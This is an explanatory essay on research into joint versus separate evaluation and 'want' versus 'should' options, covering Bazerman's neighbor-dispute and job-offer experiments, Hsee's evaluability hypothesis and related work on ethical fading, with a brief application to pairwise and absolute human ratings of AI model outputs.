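# Joint evaluation and the choice between "should" and "want" options

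## What are want and should options, and joint and separate evaluation?

Suppose a café customer sees only a slice of chocolate cake on the counter. The customer will probably decide whether to have it based mostly on how good it looks. If there is a cup of fruit salad next to the cake, the customer has to choose between them, and health is now an obvious difference. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, proposed that people lean toward the option they think they should choose when they see options side by side, and toward the one they want when they see options one at a time.

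The claim describes only a tendency, and many people choose the cake even when they can see the fruit. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin offered these two snacks to people who were holding a number in memory, as Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman recount in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (2008), a review of research on such conflicts. The share choosing cake rose from 42% among people remembering a two-digit number to 63% among those remembering a seven-digit number. Everyone could compare the two snacks, so the difference came from how much attention people had to spare.

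### Joint and separate evaluation

Joint evaluation means judging two or more options presented together. Separate evaluation means judging one option without seeing the alternative, ideally with different people judging each option. Evaluation mode is whether people see the options jointly or separately.

Both modes are common outside the laboratory. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) note in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that car buyers usually gather several candidates before deciding, while academics mostly take up research projects one at a time. A house buyer may go through both modes. She first looks at a series of houses already on the market. If she turns them all down, she must accept or reject each new house as it comes up. Hsee and colleagues suggest that she might buy quite a different type of house in each phase.

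Hsee and colleagues argue that an alternative in plain sight affects judgment differently from one that a person would have to think up. One could object that nobody ever judges a single option, since a person thinking about a film is also implicitly thinking about what else to do with the evening. Theories of rational choice treat every decision as a choice between alternatives for that reason. Hsee and colleagues accept this as an account of how people ought to decide, but their claim is about how people actually judge.

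Joint and separate evaluation are the ends of a continuum. The house buyer who sees one house today will probably compare it with the houses she remembers from last month. In an experiment, evaluation is purely separate if one group judges option A, another group judges option B, and neither group knows of the other option. If the same people judge A and then B, they may recall A while judging B, which makes their judgment of B partly joint. A researcher who treats this second design as separate evaluation is likely to find a smaller difference between the modes than one who uses separate groups.

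A joint-separate reversal occurs when people favor one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a music dictionary in a used book store. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more money for the larger, torn one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. The difference in separate evaluation was weak (p = .1), but the shift between the two modes was clear (p < .001). Hsee attributes the reversal to the low evaluability of the number of entries, since it is hard to tell whether 10,000 is a lot without something to compare it with.

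The want/should proposition, a more exact form of the 1998 claim, is that people give more weight to should attributes in joint evaluation and to want attributes in separate evaluation. An attribute is any feature on which options differ, such as a snack's taste or its effect on health.

### Evaluation mode and response scale

Evaluation mode is how many options a person sees at once. It is easy to confuse with the response scale, which is the form of the answer, such as a choice, a rating or a price. Much of the literature calls the response scale the "evaluation scale". William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn distinguished evaluation mode from the response scale in 1987. Until then, research on preference reversals had mostly concerned the response scale. In the best-known case, people choose one of two gambles but name a higher selling price for the other.

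Mode and scale can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Rating or price for each option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| **One option in view** | A student sees one dictionary and names a price for it | A house buyer accepts or rejects the one house on offer |
| **Two options in view** | A student sees both dictionaries and names a price for each | A customer takes the cake or the fruit salad |

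People tend to overlook the combination in which someone accepts or rejects a single offer, because the word "choice" suggests at least two options. It matters in practice because most job offers and donation requests arrive this way.

The table also helps in interpreting experiments. Hsee's students named a price in every condition, so only the evaluation mode changed, and it must have caused the reversal. The 1992 neighbor-dispute experiment, the first explicit demonstration of a joint-separate reversal, compared choices between two settlements with ratings of single settlements, which changed both the mode and the scale. Its result could reflect an effect of comparison, an effect of choosing, or both.

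### Two selves

In 1998, Bazerman and his co-authors applied the words "want" and "should" first to parts of a person, and then to options. They described a want self, which is emotional, impulsive and hot-headed, and a should self, which is rational, thoughtful and cool-headed. They meant this as a figure of speech, claiming only that people often behave as if two agents lived in one head.

Some evidence supports the distinction. In *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) ran three studies on conflicts such as whether to avoid credit-card debt or make one more purchase. They could distinguish the two selves empirically and found that behavior followed the want self more closely.

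Bazerman and colleagues warned against assuming that the should self is right, because a hunch may rest on information that a person cannot easily put into words. They saw disagreement between the selves as a sign that the person needs to think harder about what each has to offer.

### The 2008 definition

Talk of selves does not tell a researcher which of two snacks is the want option. Milkman and colleagues supplied a test based on when each option pays off. They used the economist's notion of utility, meaning roughly the benefit or satisfaction a person gets from something. Write u₀ for the utility an option gives at the moment of consumption and u₁, u₂ and so on for its utility in later periods. Of two options W and S, W is the want option and S the should option if and only if both of these hold:

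- u₀(W) > u₀(S)
- the sum of δᵗuₜ(W) over all later periods t is less than the sum of δᵗuₜ(S) over the same periods

The discount factor δ is just under 1, so that utility in the future counts for almost as much as utility now.

For example, suppose the cake gives 6 units of utility today but reduces utility by 1 unit in each of three later periods, while the fruit salad gives 2 units today and 1 unit in each of those later periods.

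| | Today | Three later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Fruit salad | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The cake scores higher than the fruit salad today (6 against 2) but lower later (−3 against 3), so the cake is the want option and the fruit salad is the should option. These totals leave out discounting, which would hardly matter, since with δ at 0.99 the later totals become about −2.94 and 2.94.

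With these numbers, a rational person takes the fruit, because 5 is more than 3. Now suppose it is the customer's birthday and the cake is worth 10 units today. Its total rises to 7, so the rational choice is the cake, even though the cake is still the want option and the fruit is still the should option. Under the definition, then, either option can be the rational one. Milkman and colleagues say this explicitly, and *Want-Should Conflict*, a later review by Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues that uses the same definition, repeats it.

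Milkman and colleagues think that people err more often, and more seriously, by taking the want option. They cite, among other evidence, a 1997 survey in which 55% of respondents said they were behind on their savings goals and 6% said they were ahead. Bitterly and colleagues agree, but they also describe people who make the opposite mistake, called hyperopia, and indulge too little because indulgence makes them feel wasteful or immoral. Whether a rise in should choices is an improvement therefore depends on what the people choosing stood to gain from each option.

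The labels also depend on what an option is compared with. Pizza is a want option next to a salad, and an action film is one next to a history documentary. But a fruit salad might be the want option next to raw kale.

Bitterly and colleagues concede that a definition in terms of utility over time leaves out feeling. Many experiments in this literature contrast an option with emotional pull with a duller one that people consider more important, and this contrast has little to do with when the benefits arrive. A charity for polar bear cubs, for example, does not produce benefits sooner than a charity for malaria research. In the broader usage that covers these cases, a want option is the one with stronger immediate or emotional appeal, and a should option is the one a person thinks they ought to take for prudential, moral or financial reasons.

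### Three meanings of "should"

That list of reasons combines different meanings of "should". Researchers have used "should option" for statements as different as "I should eat the fruit", "I should report the fraud" and "I should take the better-paid job", often without remarking on the difference. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, introduce the topic with two things people should do but don't want to do, saving more money and using less gas. Saving benefits the saver, while using less gas mostly benefits other people. Tenbrunsel's later work on ethics mainly uses the moral meaning. Notre Dame News summarizes her account of "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision, as the want self dominating and leading to unethical behavior.

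The prudent choice and the moral choice can differ. Bazerman and Gino (2012), in *Behavioral Ethics*, give the example of an employee who could stop the production of an unsafe product by blowing the whistle, but would risk losing a job. Reporting the product is the moral choice even though staying silent is more prudent. The 2008 definition handles such a case awkwardly because it counts only the chooser's own utility. Milkman and colleagues classify a vote for a gasoline tax as a should choice because the voter will breathe cleaner air and feel proud afterwards. If the whistleblower loses a career and gets no such satisfaction in return, the definition does not count reporting the product as a should option, even though it is right.

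Money and morality conflict in one of the standard experiments. Bazerman and other co-authors (1994) described two hypothetical jobs. One paid the applicant the same as other new hires. The other paid the applicant more, but paid other new hires more still. Milkman and colleagues label the higher-paying job the should option and the equal-pay job the want option, because unequal treatment is upsetting immediately while the extra salary lasts. Someone who objects to unequal pay on principle would swap the labels. Lowenthal's (1993) voting study has a similar problem. The should candidate promises 5,000 new jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, while the want candidate promises 1,000 and has a clean record. A voter could have moral reasons for supporting either.

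Should behaviors can also conflict with each other. Exercising and saving money are both textbook examples, but Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that gym members regularly paid a high fee for unlimited visits when paying per visit would have cost them less. A person who buys the unlimited plan in the hope of exercising more may be making a sensible choice for their health while wasting money.

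Because of this mixture, a finding about one kind of "should" may not hold for another. If applicants who compare two jobs move toward the higher salary, money has gained weight in joint evaluation. This does not show that moral considerations gain weight too, and here the attribute that lost weight was equal treatment, which many people would call the moral one.

### Pairwise labels and absolute ratings

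The same distinctions apply to the human judgments that developers use to train AI language models. The people who judge a model's output are called annotators. To give a pairwise label, an annotator looks at two answers together and records which one they prefer. To give an absolute rating, an annotator scores one answer on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 7.

Pairwise labels and absolute ratings differ in both mode and scale. In the table of modes and scales, pairwise labels belong with the customer who picks the cake or the fruit, and absolute ratings belong with the student who prices a single dictionary. If pairwise labels favored the more ethical answer more often than absolute ratings do, the cause could be the comparison, the act of choosing, or both. A developer could test these causes separately by having annotators score two answers side by side, or accept or reject one answer alone.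 Absolute ratings are seldom purely separate evaluations, because an annotator who has just scored forty answers to similar questions is likely to remember some of them.

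## What did Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni claim, and on what evidence?

The 1998 article was theoretical and drew on experiments that had already been published. The oldest experiment involved two neighbors and a vacant lot.

### The neighbor dispute

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, studied how much people care about their own payoff and about how it compares with someone else's. Participants read about two neighbors in dispute over a vacant lot between their houses. The neighbors had to divide the revenue from selling it in some versions and a tax bill in others. Each participant took the side of one homeowner and judged settlements that stated an amount for each neighbor. According to a review by Hsee and colleagues, the researchers varied how much the participant got and whether the neighbor got the same or more.

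Two of the settlements illustrate the result:

| | For the participant | For the neighbor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal settlement | $600 | $800 | $1,400 |
| Equal settlement | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

In joint evaluation, participants saw the two settlements together and said which was more acceptable; 75% chose the unequal one. In separate evaluation, participants saw one settlement at a time and rated its acceptability on a scale; 71% rated the equal one higher. If both percentages hold for the same population, at least 46% of people (75 + 71 − 100) would favor the unequal settlement when comparing the two and the equal one when rating them separately, so a few undecided people can't explain the reversal.

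The 71% figure comes from comparing two ratings by the same person, and Milkman and colleagues confirm that participants saw the settlements in sequence. The evaluations were therefore not fully separate, and the gap might have been even wider if a different group had rated each settlement.

The change from ratings to a choice is a more serious problem. People rating how acceptable a settlement is may think about whether it ends a quarrel fairly, but may think about the money when they have to pick one of two. If so, some of the shift came from choosing instead of rating. Hsee's dictionary experiment avoids this problem, but it didn't involve how fairly anyone was treated.

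### What the equal settlement costs

Both neighbors do better under the unequal settlement. Insisting on equality costs the participant $100 and the neighbor $300.

Bazerman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that people who choose between outcomes care more about their own payoffs, and less about relative payoffs, than people who judge a single outcome. The choices fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a participant who wished the neighbor well, or one who wanted the two households to have as much as possible in total. The participant's and the neighbor's payoffs rise together in this pair, so the choice doesn't reveal which of these motives the participant had.

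The liking for equality is ambiguous too. The neighbor never got less than the participant, so inequality always left the participant behind. Someone who gives a low rating to $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor may object to unequal treatment on principle, or may dislike getting less than the neighbor. A pair such as $600 for the participant and $400 for the neighbor, against $500 each, would help tell these motives apart. The participant's extra $100 would come out of the neighbor's share, so someone who cares about fairness to others would have a reason to turn it down. The 1992 result doesn't show whether comparing the options would move people toward the $600 in that case.

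### Job offers and a recruitment study

Bazerman, Schroth and colleagues (1994), in *The inconsistent role of comparison others and procedural justice*, took the question to the job market, with hypothetical job offers for MBA students. In the first of two studies, the offers differed in salary and in how that salary compared with what the company paid other people. Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, give an example:

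| | Salary for the applicant | Salary for similar candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-pay job | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Higher-paying job | $85,000 | $95,000 |

Milkman and colleagues report that the vast majority of participants who saw such offers together preferred the higher-paying job. When participants considered each offer separately, more said they would accept the equal-pay job than the higher-paying one.

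Participants in the two conditions gave more similar kinds of answers here than in the neighbor dispute, because accepting a job is a decision rather than a rating. The kinds of answers still weren't identical, since an applicant who sees the offers separately can accept both, while one who sees them together has to give one up.

The second study replaced other people's salaries with procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an organization makes decisions, regardless of what it decides. An applicant might learn, for example, that a firm consults its staff before changing their duties. Participants again gave this information more weight when they evaluated a single offer than when they evaluated several at once. Envy of a better-paid colleague can't easily explain this result, so the second study is better evidence than the first that a concern for fairness loses weight in joint evaluation.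 But the applicant would benefit from working under fair procedures, so the study did not set the applicant's interests against anyone else's.

Bazerman and colleagues explained the 1994 results without mentioning wants or shoulds. They argued that an applicant with only one offer has nothing to compare it with, and so judges its worth by what the company pays other people or how fairly it treats them. An applicant with several offers can compare the salaries directly and has less need of such clues. On this account, people who prefer the equal-pay job are not giving in to their feelings. They may not even value equality for its own sake, since a colleague's $95,000 may matter to them mainly as a sign that $85,000 is low. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis develops the same idea.

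A 1993 experiment by Hsee gives some reason to think that fairness isn't essential to the effect, because it didn't involve anyone else's pay. Hsee and colleagues describe two salaries over four years, one higher but falling each year and the other lower but rising. Respondents slightly preferred the higher salary when they saw both, and favored the rising one when they saw only one. Here too, money mattered more in joint evaluation, and the pleasant upward trend mattered less.

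Sally Blount and Bazerman found a related inconsistency in 1996 when recruiting participants for an experiment. People were again inconsistent in how much weight they gave to the absolute payment and to how it compared with other people's payments. Hsee and colleagues think the result can be analyzed in the same way as the neighbor dispute. The setting is closer to ordinary life than an imaginary vacant lot, since people deciding whether to join a study must decide whether to give up some time for money.

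### How the 1998 article explained the reversals

In 1998 Bazerman and colleagues offered an explanation based on inner conflict between a "want" self and a "should" self. They held that the want self dominates at the moment of decision, and that it tends to dominate when a person is deciding about a single option, because she then has less need to justify her decision. She can accept the option because it appeals to her or refuse it because it offends her. If there are two options, she has to pass one over and may feel that she needs a reason. According to the article, this need activates the should self.

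Ten years later, Milkman and colleagues summarized the argument with more stress on trade-offs. In their account, comparing options directly forces people to weigh costs and benefits, while evaluating a single option does not prompt them to do so.

In the neighbor dispute, a homeowner who sees only the settlement that gives her $600 and her neighbor $800 mainly notices that her neighbor gets more, and she resents it. If she also sees the option of $500 each, she can tell that avoiding the resentment would cost her $100. She would have trouble justifying that, even to herself, so she takes the $600. In this interpretation, her own payoff is the "should" attribute and equality with the neighbor is the "want" attribute.

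This labeling matters for all later research based on the proposition. In the original experiments, the "should" option meant more money for the participant, and people gave fairness less weight when they compared options. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe these experiments without the words "want" and "should", and their description, a shift from fairness to "outcome maximization", is closer to what the participants did.

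The labels also depend on Milkman and colleagues' assumption that the displeasure of getting less than others is brief while the benefit of the extra money lasts. This is plausible for a single payment but less so for a job, where an employee who resents earning $10,000 less than her colleagues may be reminded of it every payday. If her resentment lasts as long as the salary and outweighs the extra money, the higher-paying job no longer meets the 2008 definition of a should option.

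Another difficulty is that the labels came after the data. If another theorist had decided that people think they should insist on equality but want the extra money, the same 75% and 71% would support the opposite proposition, that comparison strengthens the want option. The reversal therefore cannot by itself show that should attributes gain weight in joint evaluation. Researchers also need an independent way to identify each option, such as asking a separate group of people which settlement they would want and which they think they should accept.

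Bazerman later worked with labels of this kind. For a study of DVD rentals in 2007, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman asked survey respondents to rate how far each of 500 films was a "want" film and how far it was a "should" film. They used the average ratings to score the rest of a rental company's catalogue, then examined its customers' behavior. The study was about delay, not evaluation mode, but its method avoids the problem because the people who supplied the labels were not the customers being studied.

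As the title of their 1998 article suggests, Bazerman and colleagues also advised people to negotiate with the want self instead of trying to silence it, because the want self can override the should self at the moment of decision. For example, someone who resolves never to buy anything frivolous may soon break the resolution, but might keep to a small monthly allowance for such purchases.

This advice is in tension with the claim that the want self dominates at the moment of decision. A person comparing two options is still making a decision, so her want self should have some advantage then too, although comparison may reduce that advantage without removing it.

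### The ultimatum game

The claim about the moment of decision concerns time, and researchers can test it without varying the number of options. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) did so using the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, both players get the amounts proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

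Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2. A responder who cares only about money will accept, since $2 is better than nothing, but one who finds the offer insulting may reject it, giving up $2 so that the proposer loses $8.

If the labels from the neighbor dispute carry over to this game, accepting the $2 is the "should" response and rejecting it is the "want" response. The responder who rejects resembles the homeowner who prefers $500 each, because both give up money to avoid an unequal division. The labels are open to the same doubt here, because someone who thinks that people ought not to get away with greedy offers has a moral reason to reject, and would say that accepting the $2 without protest is the temptation.

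O'Connor and colleagues found that what people want changes between thinking ahead about a decision and making it, while their view of what they should do is steadier. This fits a 1996 argument by George Loewenstein, a co-author of the neighbor-dispute experiment. He held that hunger, craving and strong emotion often overwhelm people at the moment of decision, and that people's calmer statements of their preferences leave these forces out.

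O'Connor and colleagues also found that taking a want perspective or a should perspective can have a significant effect on what people do. This supports one link in the 1998 argument. If comparing options leads people to think about what they should do, their behavior may well change. But none of the researchers' findings concerns how many options people had in front of them, so the claim that comparing options leads people to think this way needs separate evidence.

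### The Ethical Mirage

In 2010 Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni published *The Ethical Mirage* with Kristina Diekmann, a management professor at the University of Utah who had worked on the job-offer study. The paper is about why people believe they are more ethical than they are, and it uses "should" in an explicitly ethical sense.

Tenbrunsel and her co-authors divide the process into prediction, action and recollection. When people predict how they will behave, the should self dominates, and they expect to do the right thing. When they act, the want self dominates. Afterwards the should self dominates again, and people remember their conduct as better than it was. In *We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are, Research Says* (2010), a University of Utah press release, Diekmann gives the example of a negotiator who knows she should be honest with a client. During the negotiation, her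 desire to close the deal may lead her to make misleading statements, which she later justifies to others.

The negotiator may be dishonest without having decided to be, because ethical fading may keep her from noticing that honesty is at issue. Diekmann argues that her flattering memory then does further harm, because people who wrongly believe they are ethical see nothing to correct and are likely to carry on as before. Tenbrunsel thinks the same pattern helps to explain why most people wrongly rate themselves as more ethical than most of their peers.

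Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on job interviews that the psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance published in 2001. *We're not as ethical as we think we are*, the University of Notre Dame's announcement of the 2010 paper, describes the experiment. Participants imagined being a young woman whose male interviewer asks whether she has a boyfriend, whether people find her desirable, and whether she thinks women should wear bras to work. Of these participants, 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer, 62% that they would ask why he wanted to know or tell him that the question was inappropriate, and 28% that they would do something more drastic, such as walk out.

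In the actual interviews, nobody refused to answer. Of the women interviewed, 52% ignored the harassment and answered the questions, and 26% politely asked the interviewer why he was asking.

The experiment is good evidence that people predict their own behavior badly. It is less clear what it shows about want and should. The women may have answered because they wanted the job, which would fit the theory. But people who imagine an interview may also underestimate how intimidating it will be. In that case they mispredicted a feeling, and a second self isn't needed to explain the error. A candidate who needs the job might also calmly judge that she should answer and complain later.

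It is also an odd example of unethical behavior, because only the interviewer behaved badly. The women stood up for themselves less firmly than others had predicted, but they wronged nobody. The negotiator who misleads a client is a much better illustration of ethical fading, though only an illustration. The interviews also provide little evidence about recollection, since the study compared predictions with behavior.

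The 2010 account, like the 2002 research, is about time. A negotiator moves from should to want as the deal gets closer, whether she is considering one offer or five. The participants in the early neighbor-dispute and job-offer studies of evaluation mode imagined situations and said how they would respond, and *The Ethical Mirage* holds that people who do this think mainly about what they should do. If the account is right, their answers may understate the influence of the want self on real decisions, in both evaluation modes. We then don't know how large the difference between the modes would be among people with real money or a real job at stake. The 1996 recruitment study is the only founding experiment that comes close to testing this.

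The extra $100 appeals to the homeowner's should self, while her want self insists on equality, but in the negotiator's case it is the want self that is after the deal and the should self that wants to be honest. Because "should" means different things in the two cases, evidence that comparison strengthens should options doesn't show that a negotiator who compares several ways of presenting an offer will be more honest. If the pattern from the 1992 and 1994 experiments carried over to the negotiator, comparing her options would draw her attention to how much more she could earn by misleading the client.

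## Why would comparing options favor the should option?

Comparing several offers might make the negotiator more honest or only better paid, depending on why comparison changes judgment. In 1998, Bazerman and his co-authors thought that a person who sees only one option has too little need to justify herself. Hsee thought that she has too little information. In later work on ethics, Bazerman put more stress on emotion. Any of these ideas can explain why people who saw both settlements in the neighbor dispute took the unequal one, but they lead to different predictions about honesty.

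### Justification and leeway

Hsee and colleagues summarize the want/should proposition as the claim that a person judging one option alone has more leeway to do what she wants, because nothing in front of her shows what she ought to do instead. They connect this with elastic justification, Hsee's idea from the mid-1990s that when it is unclear what a person should do, considerations she could not defend influence her decision more.

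Suppose a manager has a soft spot for applicants from her old university. If one of them competes with a clearly stronger applicant, she can hire him only by turning down someone better, and she would have trouble explaining that. If he is the only applicant that week, she has to decide whether he is good enough. That question has no clear answer, so she can favor him and still believe she judged him on merit.

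Hsee used the idea to interpret a 1993 experiment by Julie Irwin and colleagues. When people valued each improvement separately, they would pay more for a better VCR than for cleaner air in Denver, but when they compared the two, they favored cleaner air. Hsee reasoned that a better VCR is harder to justify, and that people are less sure what they should do when they see only one option.

The experiment has other possible explanations. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people who price clean air on its own may think only of the air they will breathe themselves. When they have to choose between the air and the VCR, they may notice that taking the VCR would give them a trivial benefit while denying everyone in Denver cleaner air, and feel selfish. In that case, comparison leads people to count benefits to others, which is a bigger change than giving the same benefits more weight. Irwin's group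 explained the result by the difference between choosing and pricing. According to Hsee and colleagues, people chose when they saw both options and named prices when they saw one, so the experiment has the same flaw as the neighbor dispute.

### Evaluability

Hsee's own explanation, from 1996, relies on how easily people can evaluate an attribute, not on a conflict of motives. An attribute is hard to evaluate if a person who knows its exact value still can't tell how good that value is without a comparison. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveler who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. She knows what $50 is worth, but not whether it is a good price for a room in that country. A regular visitor would know, so evaluability depends on the person as well as the attribute.

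The regular visitor knows something about how prices vary. Hsee and colleagues worked out how people with different amounts of this knowledge should judge single values. Someone who knows only that higher is better should rate all values about the same. If she also knows the average, she should rate anything above it as good and anything below it as bad, with little distinction among the good values. If she knows the worst and best possible values, her ratings should rise steadily from the worst to the best, and more steeply when the range is narrow.

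To test this, they asked 294 college students to play the part of an admissions officer. Each student read about a foreign applicant named Jane and her score on an invented Academic Potential Exam, then rated her potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Jane's score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, depending on the student. Some students learned nothing else about the exam, some learned the average score, and some learned the best and worst scores.

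| What the student knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students told neither the average nor the range, the best score earned Jane only 0.71 points more than the worst, and the differences were not statistically significant. Among students who knew the average, her ratings jumped clearly between 1,200 and 1,300 and changed little on either side. Among students who knew the range, the gap between best and worst grew to 5.26 points, and the ratings for all the scores differed significantly from one another. Although nobody in the study compared two applicants, a single sentence about the exam affected judgments much as a second applicant might have.

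### From evaluability to a reversal

A preference reversal requires two attributes, one hard to evaluate and one easy, with each option better on one of them. In separate evaluation, the hard attribute has little effect on the ratings, so the option that is better on the easy attribute gets higher ratings. In joint evaluation, people can see which option is better on each attribute. This mainly increases the influence of the hard attribute, because people could already judge the easy one. If the hard attribute matters enough to them, their preference reverses.

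The music dictionaries fit this pattern, but Hsee devised his explanation to account for results of that kind, so he needed a case where he could predict the direction in advance. He asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered the experienced candidate more, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one.

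Hsee also asked the students who saw one candidate to rate, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what the figures meant. The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY programs. These ratings matter because they identify the hard attribute independently of the reversal it is supposed to explain.

He then varied evaluability while keeping the options the same. In the most informative of these experiments, 202 students named prices for one or both of two CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Every student learned that lower distortion means better sound. In half the conditions, students also learned that most models on the market have a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%.

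| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range of distortion not given** | | | |
| Joint evaluation | $228 | $204 | +$24 |
| Separate evaluation | $212 | $256 | −$44 |
| **Range of distortion given** | | | |
| Joint evaluation | $222 | $186 | +$36 |
| Separate evaluation | $222 | $177 | +$45 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range of distortion levels. Most of the change came from the 20-disc machine, whose price in separate evaluation fell by $79, while the better-sounding machine gained only $10. Students who saw the 20-disc machine alone had apparently assumed that 0.01% distortion was acceptable until they learned that it was close to the worst on the market. A small gain in understanding was enough to change their valuations. Their average rating of how well they understood distortion rose only from 1.98 to 2.53, still well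 below the 3.22 for disc capacity.

Information can also create a reversal. In an experiment with 98 students, Hsee described two televisions by ratings for picture clarity (90 against 40) and warranty (9 against 18), at first without explaining either scale. The television with the clearer picture did better whether the two were judged together or separately. Hsee then told the students that the warranty rating was in months, and those who saw only one television now offered more if it was the one with the longer warranty, though this difference was weak (p = .12). On this evidence, a reversal occurs when one attribute is easier to evaluate than the other, and disappears when both are easy or both are hard to judge.

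### Less is better

The options so far all involved a trade-off, so a person could reasonably prefer either. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, looked for reversals where one option was worth more. In one study, 83 students imagined a good-bye gift from a friend. Some read about a $45 scarf from a store where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others about a $55 coat from a store where coats cost $50 to $500. They rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6, and the average was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the more expensive coat. If the two groups were about the same size, the reported t-value of 3.13 implies a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

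That study had no joint condition. Hsee's three other studies did, and preferences reversed in each. In one, 69 students priced ice cream with the amounts stated in ounces. In another, 98 students priced ice cream that they saw only in life-size drawings, and in the last, 104 students priced dinnerware:

| | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
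| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Drawing of a larger serving, level with the rim of its cup | $1.80 | $2.02 |
| Drawing of a smaller serving, piled above the rim of its cup | $2.23 | $1.81 |
| 40-piece dinner set, 31 pieces intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24-piece dinner set, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |

The larger dinner set contained everything in the smaller one plus six intact cups and an intact saucer. People who saw it alone noticed its broken pieces, while people who saw both sets could tell that it had more intact pieces. Hsee expected that people in the ice cream business would not undervalue a larger serving, because they know what 8 ounces is worth regardless of the cup.

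These results don't fit well with the want/should proposition as a general theory. Apart from dieters, nobody has a prudential or moral reason to prefer less ice cream, and it's hard to see why a should self would choose seven extra pieces of crockery. But Hsee also pointed out a difference that limits what we can learn about fairness from the ice cream results. How full a cup looks should make no difference to how much someone pays for the ice cream in it. Whether a company pays a colleague more may affect an employee's standing and her relations with that colleague, so she has good reason to care about it. Comparing the ice creams therefore corrects a mistake, but comparing the job offers makes people give less weight to a colleague's pay, which may deserve that weight.

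### The neighbor dispute in numbers

Hsee and colleagues assume that a homeowner who sees only one settlement can't easily tell whether $600 is a good result, but can immediately tell whether her neighbor gets the same amount. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could reverse her preference. In the model, the unequal settlement gets +3 for giving her a better payoff and −2 for being less equal. Each number is then multiplied by an evaluability, which ranges from 0, if she has no idea how good the payoff or the degree of equality is, to 1, if that is perfectly clear. The evaluability of equality is always 1, while that of payoff is 0.2 in separate evaluation and 1 in joint evaluation.

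| | Payoff | Equality | Total for the unequal settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1 × −2 = −2 | −1.4 |
| Joint evaluation | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × −2 = −2 | +1 |

The total is negative in separate evaluation, so the equal settlement gets better ratings. It is positive in joint evaluation, so she takes the $600. She cares as much about money and equality in one row as in the other, and only her ability to judge the money changes.

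A defender of the want/should proposition could accept every number in the table but interpret the multipliers differently, as the weight the homeowner gives to a should attribute: 0.2 when she has no need to justify herself and 1 when she does. The 1992 results fit both interpretations. A researcher could test them by showing homeowners a single settlement and adding that people usually get between $450 and $620 in disputes like this one. If that raised the evaluability of the payoff to 0.8, the total would be 2.4 − 2 = +0.4, and homeowners would favor the unequal settlement without seeing the equal one. The want/should proposition predicts no such change, because the added sentence gives homeowners no new reason to justify themselves.

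Evaluability explains the job offers less easily. The participants were MBA students, and Hsee and colleagues admit that such people have some idea of what salaries are normal. They suggest that seeing several offers made the salaries even easier to judge. This may be right, but comparison would make less difference if the salaries were already fairly easy to judge. In the model, a payoff evaluability of 0.7 in separate evaluation would already put the total slightly above zero, so there would be no reversal.

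### Objections to the want/should proposition

Hsee and colleagues published their review a year after the want/should article, and Bazerman co-wrote both. In the review, they call the proposition an appealing explanation for the experiments on money and fairness, but give two reasons why it can't explain joint-separate reversals in general.

One objection is that it is often hard to know beforehand which attribute is the should attribute. An employer hiring a programmer might think she should go by experience but be drawn to high grades, or the reverse. Unless the should attribute is known, the proposition cannot be used to predict which candidate will gain from comparison. Asking people independently to label the attributes would not always help, since they might well have no settled view about grades and experience with KY programs.

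The other objection is that the want/should proposition doesn't explain why a sentence about the range of distortion should eliminate the reversal in the CD changer experiment. This is a good argument against the proposition as a complete theory, but a weaker one against the 1998 account of the fairness experiments, because sound quality and disc capacity don't obviously correspond to duty and desire. The CD changer experiment shows that a difference in evaluability is enough to cause a reversal, but the reversal in the neighbor dispute could still have another cause.

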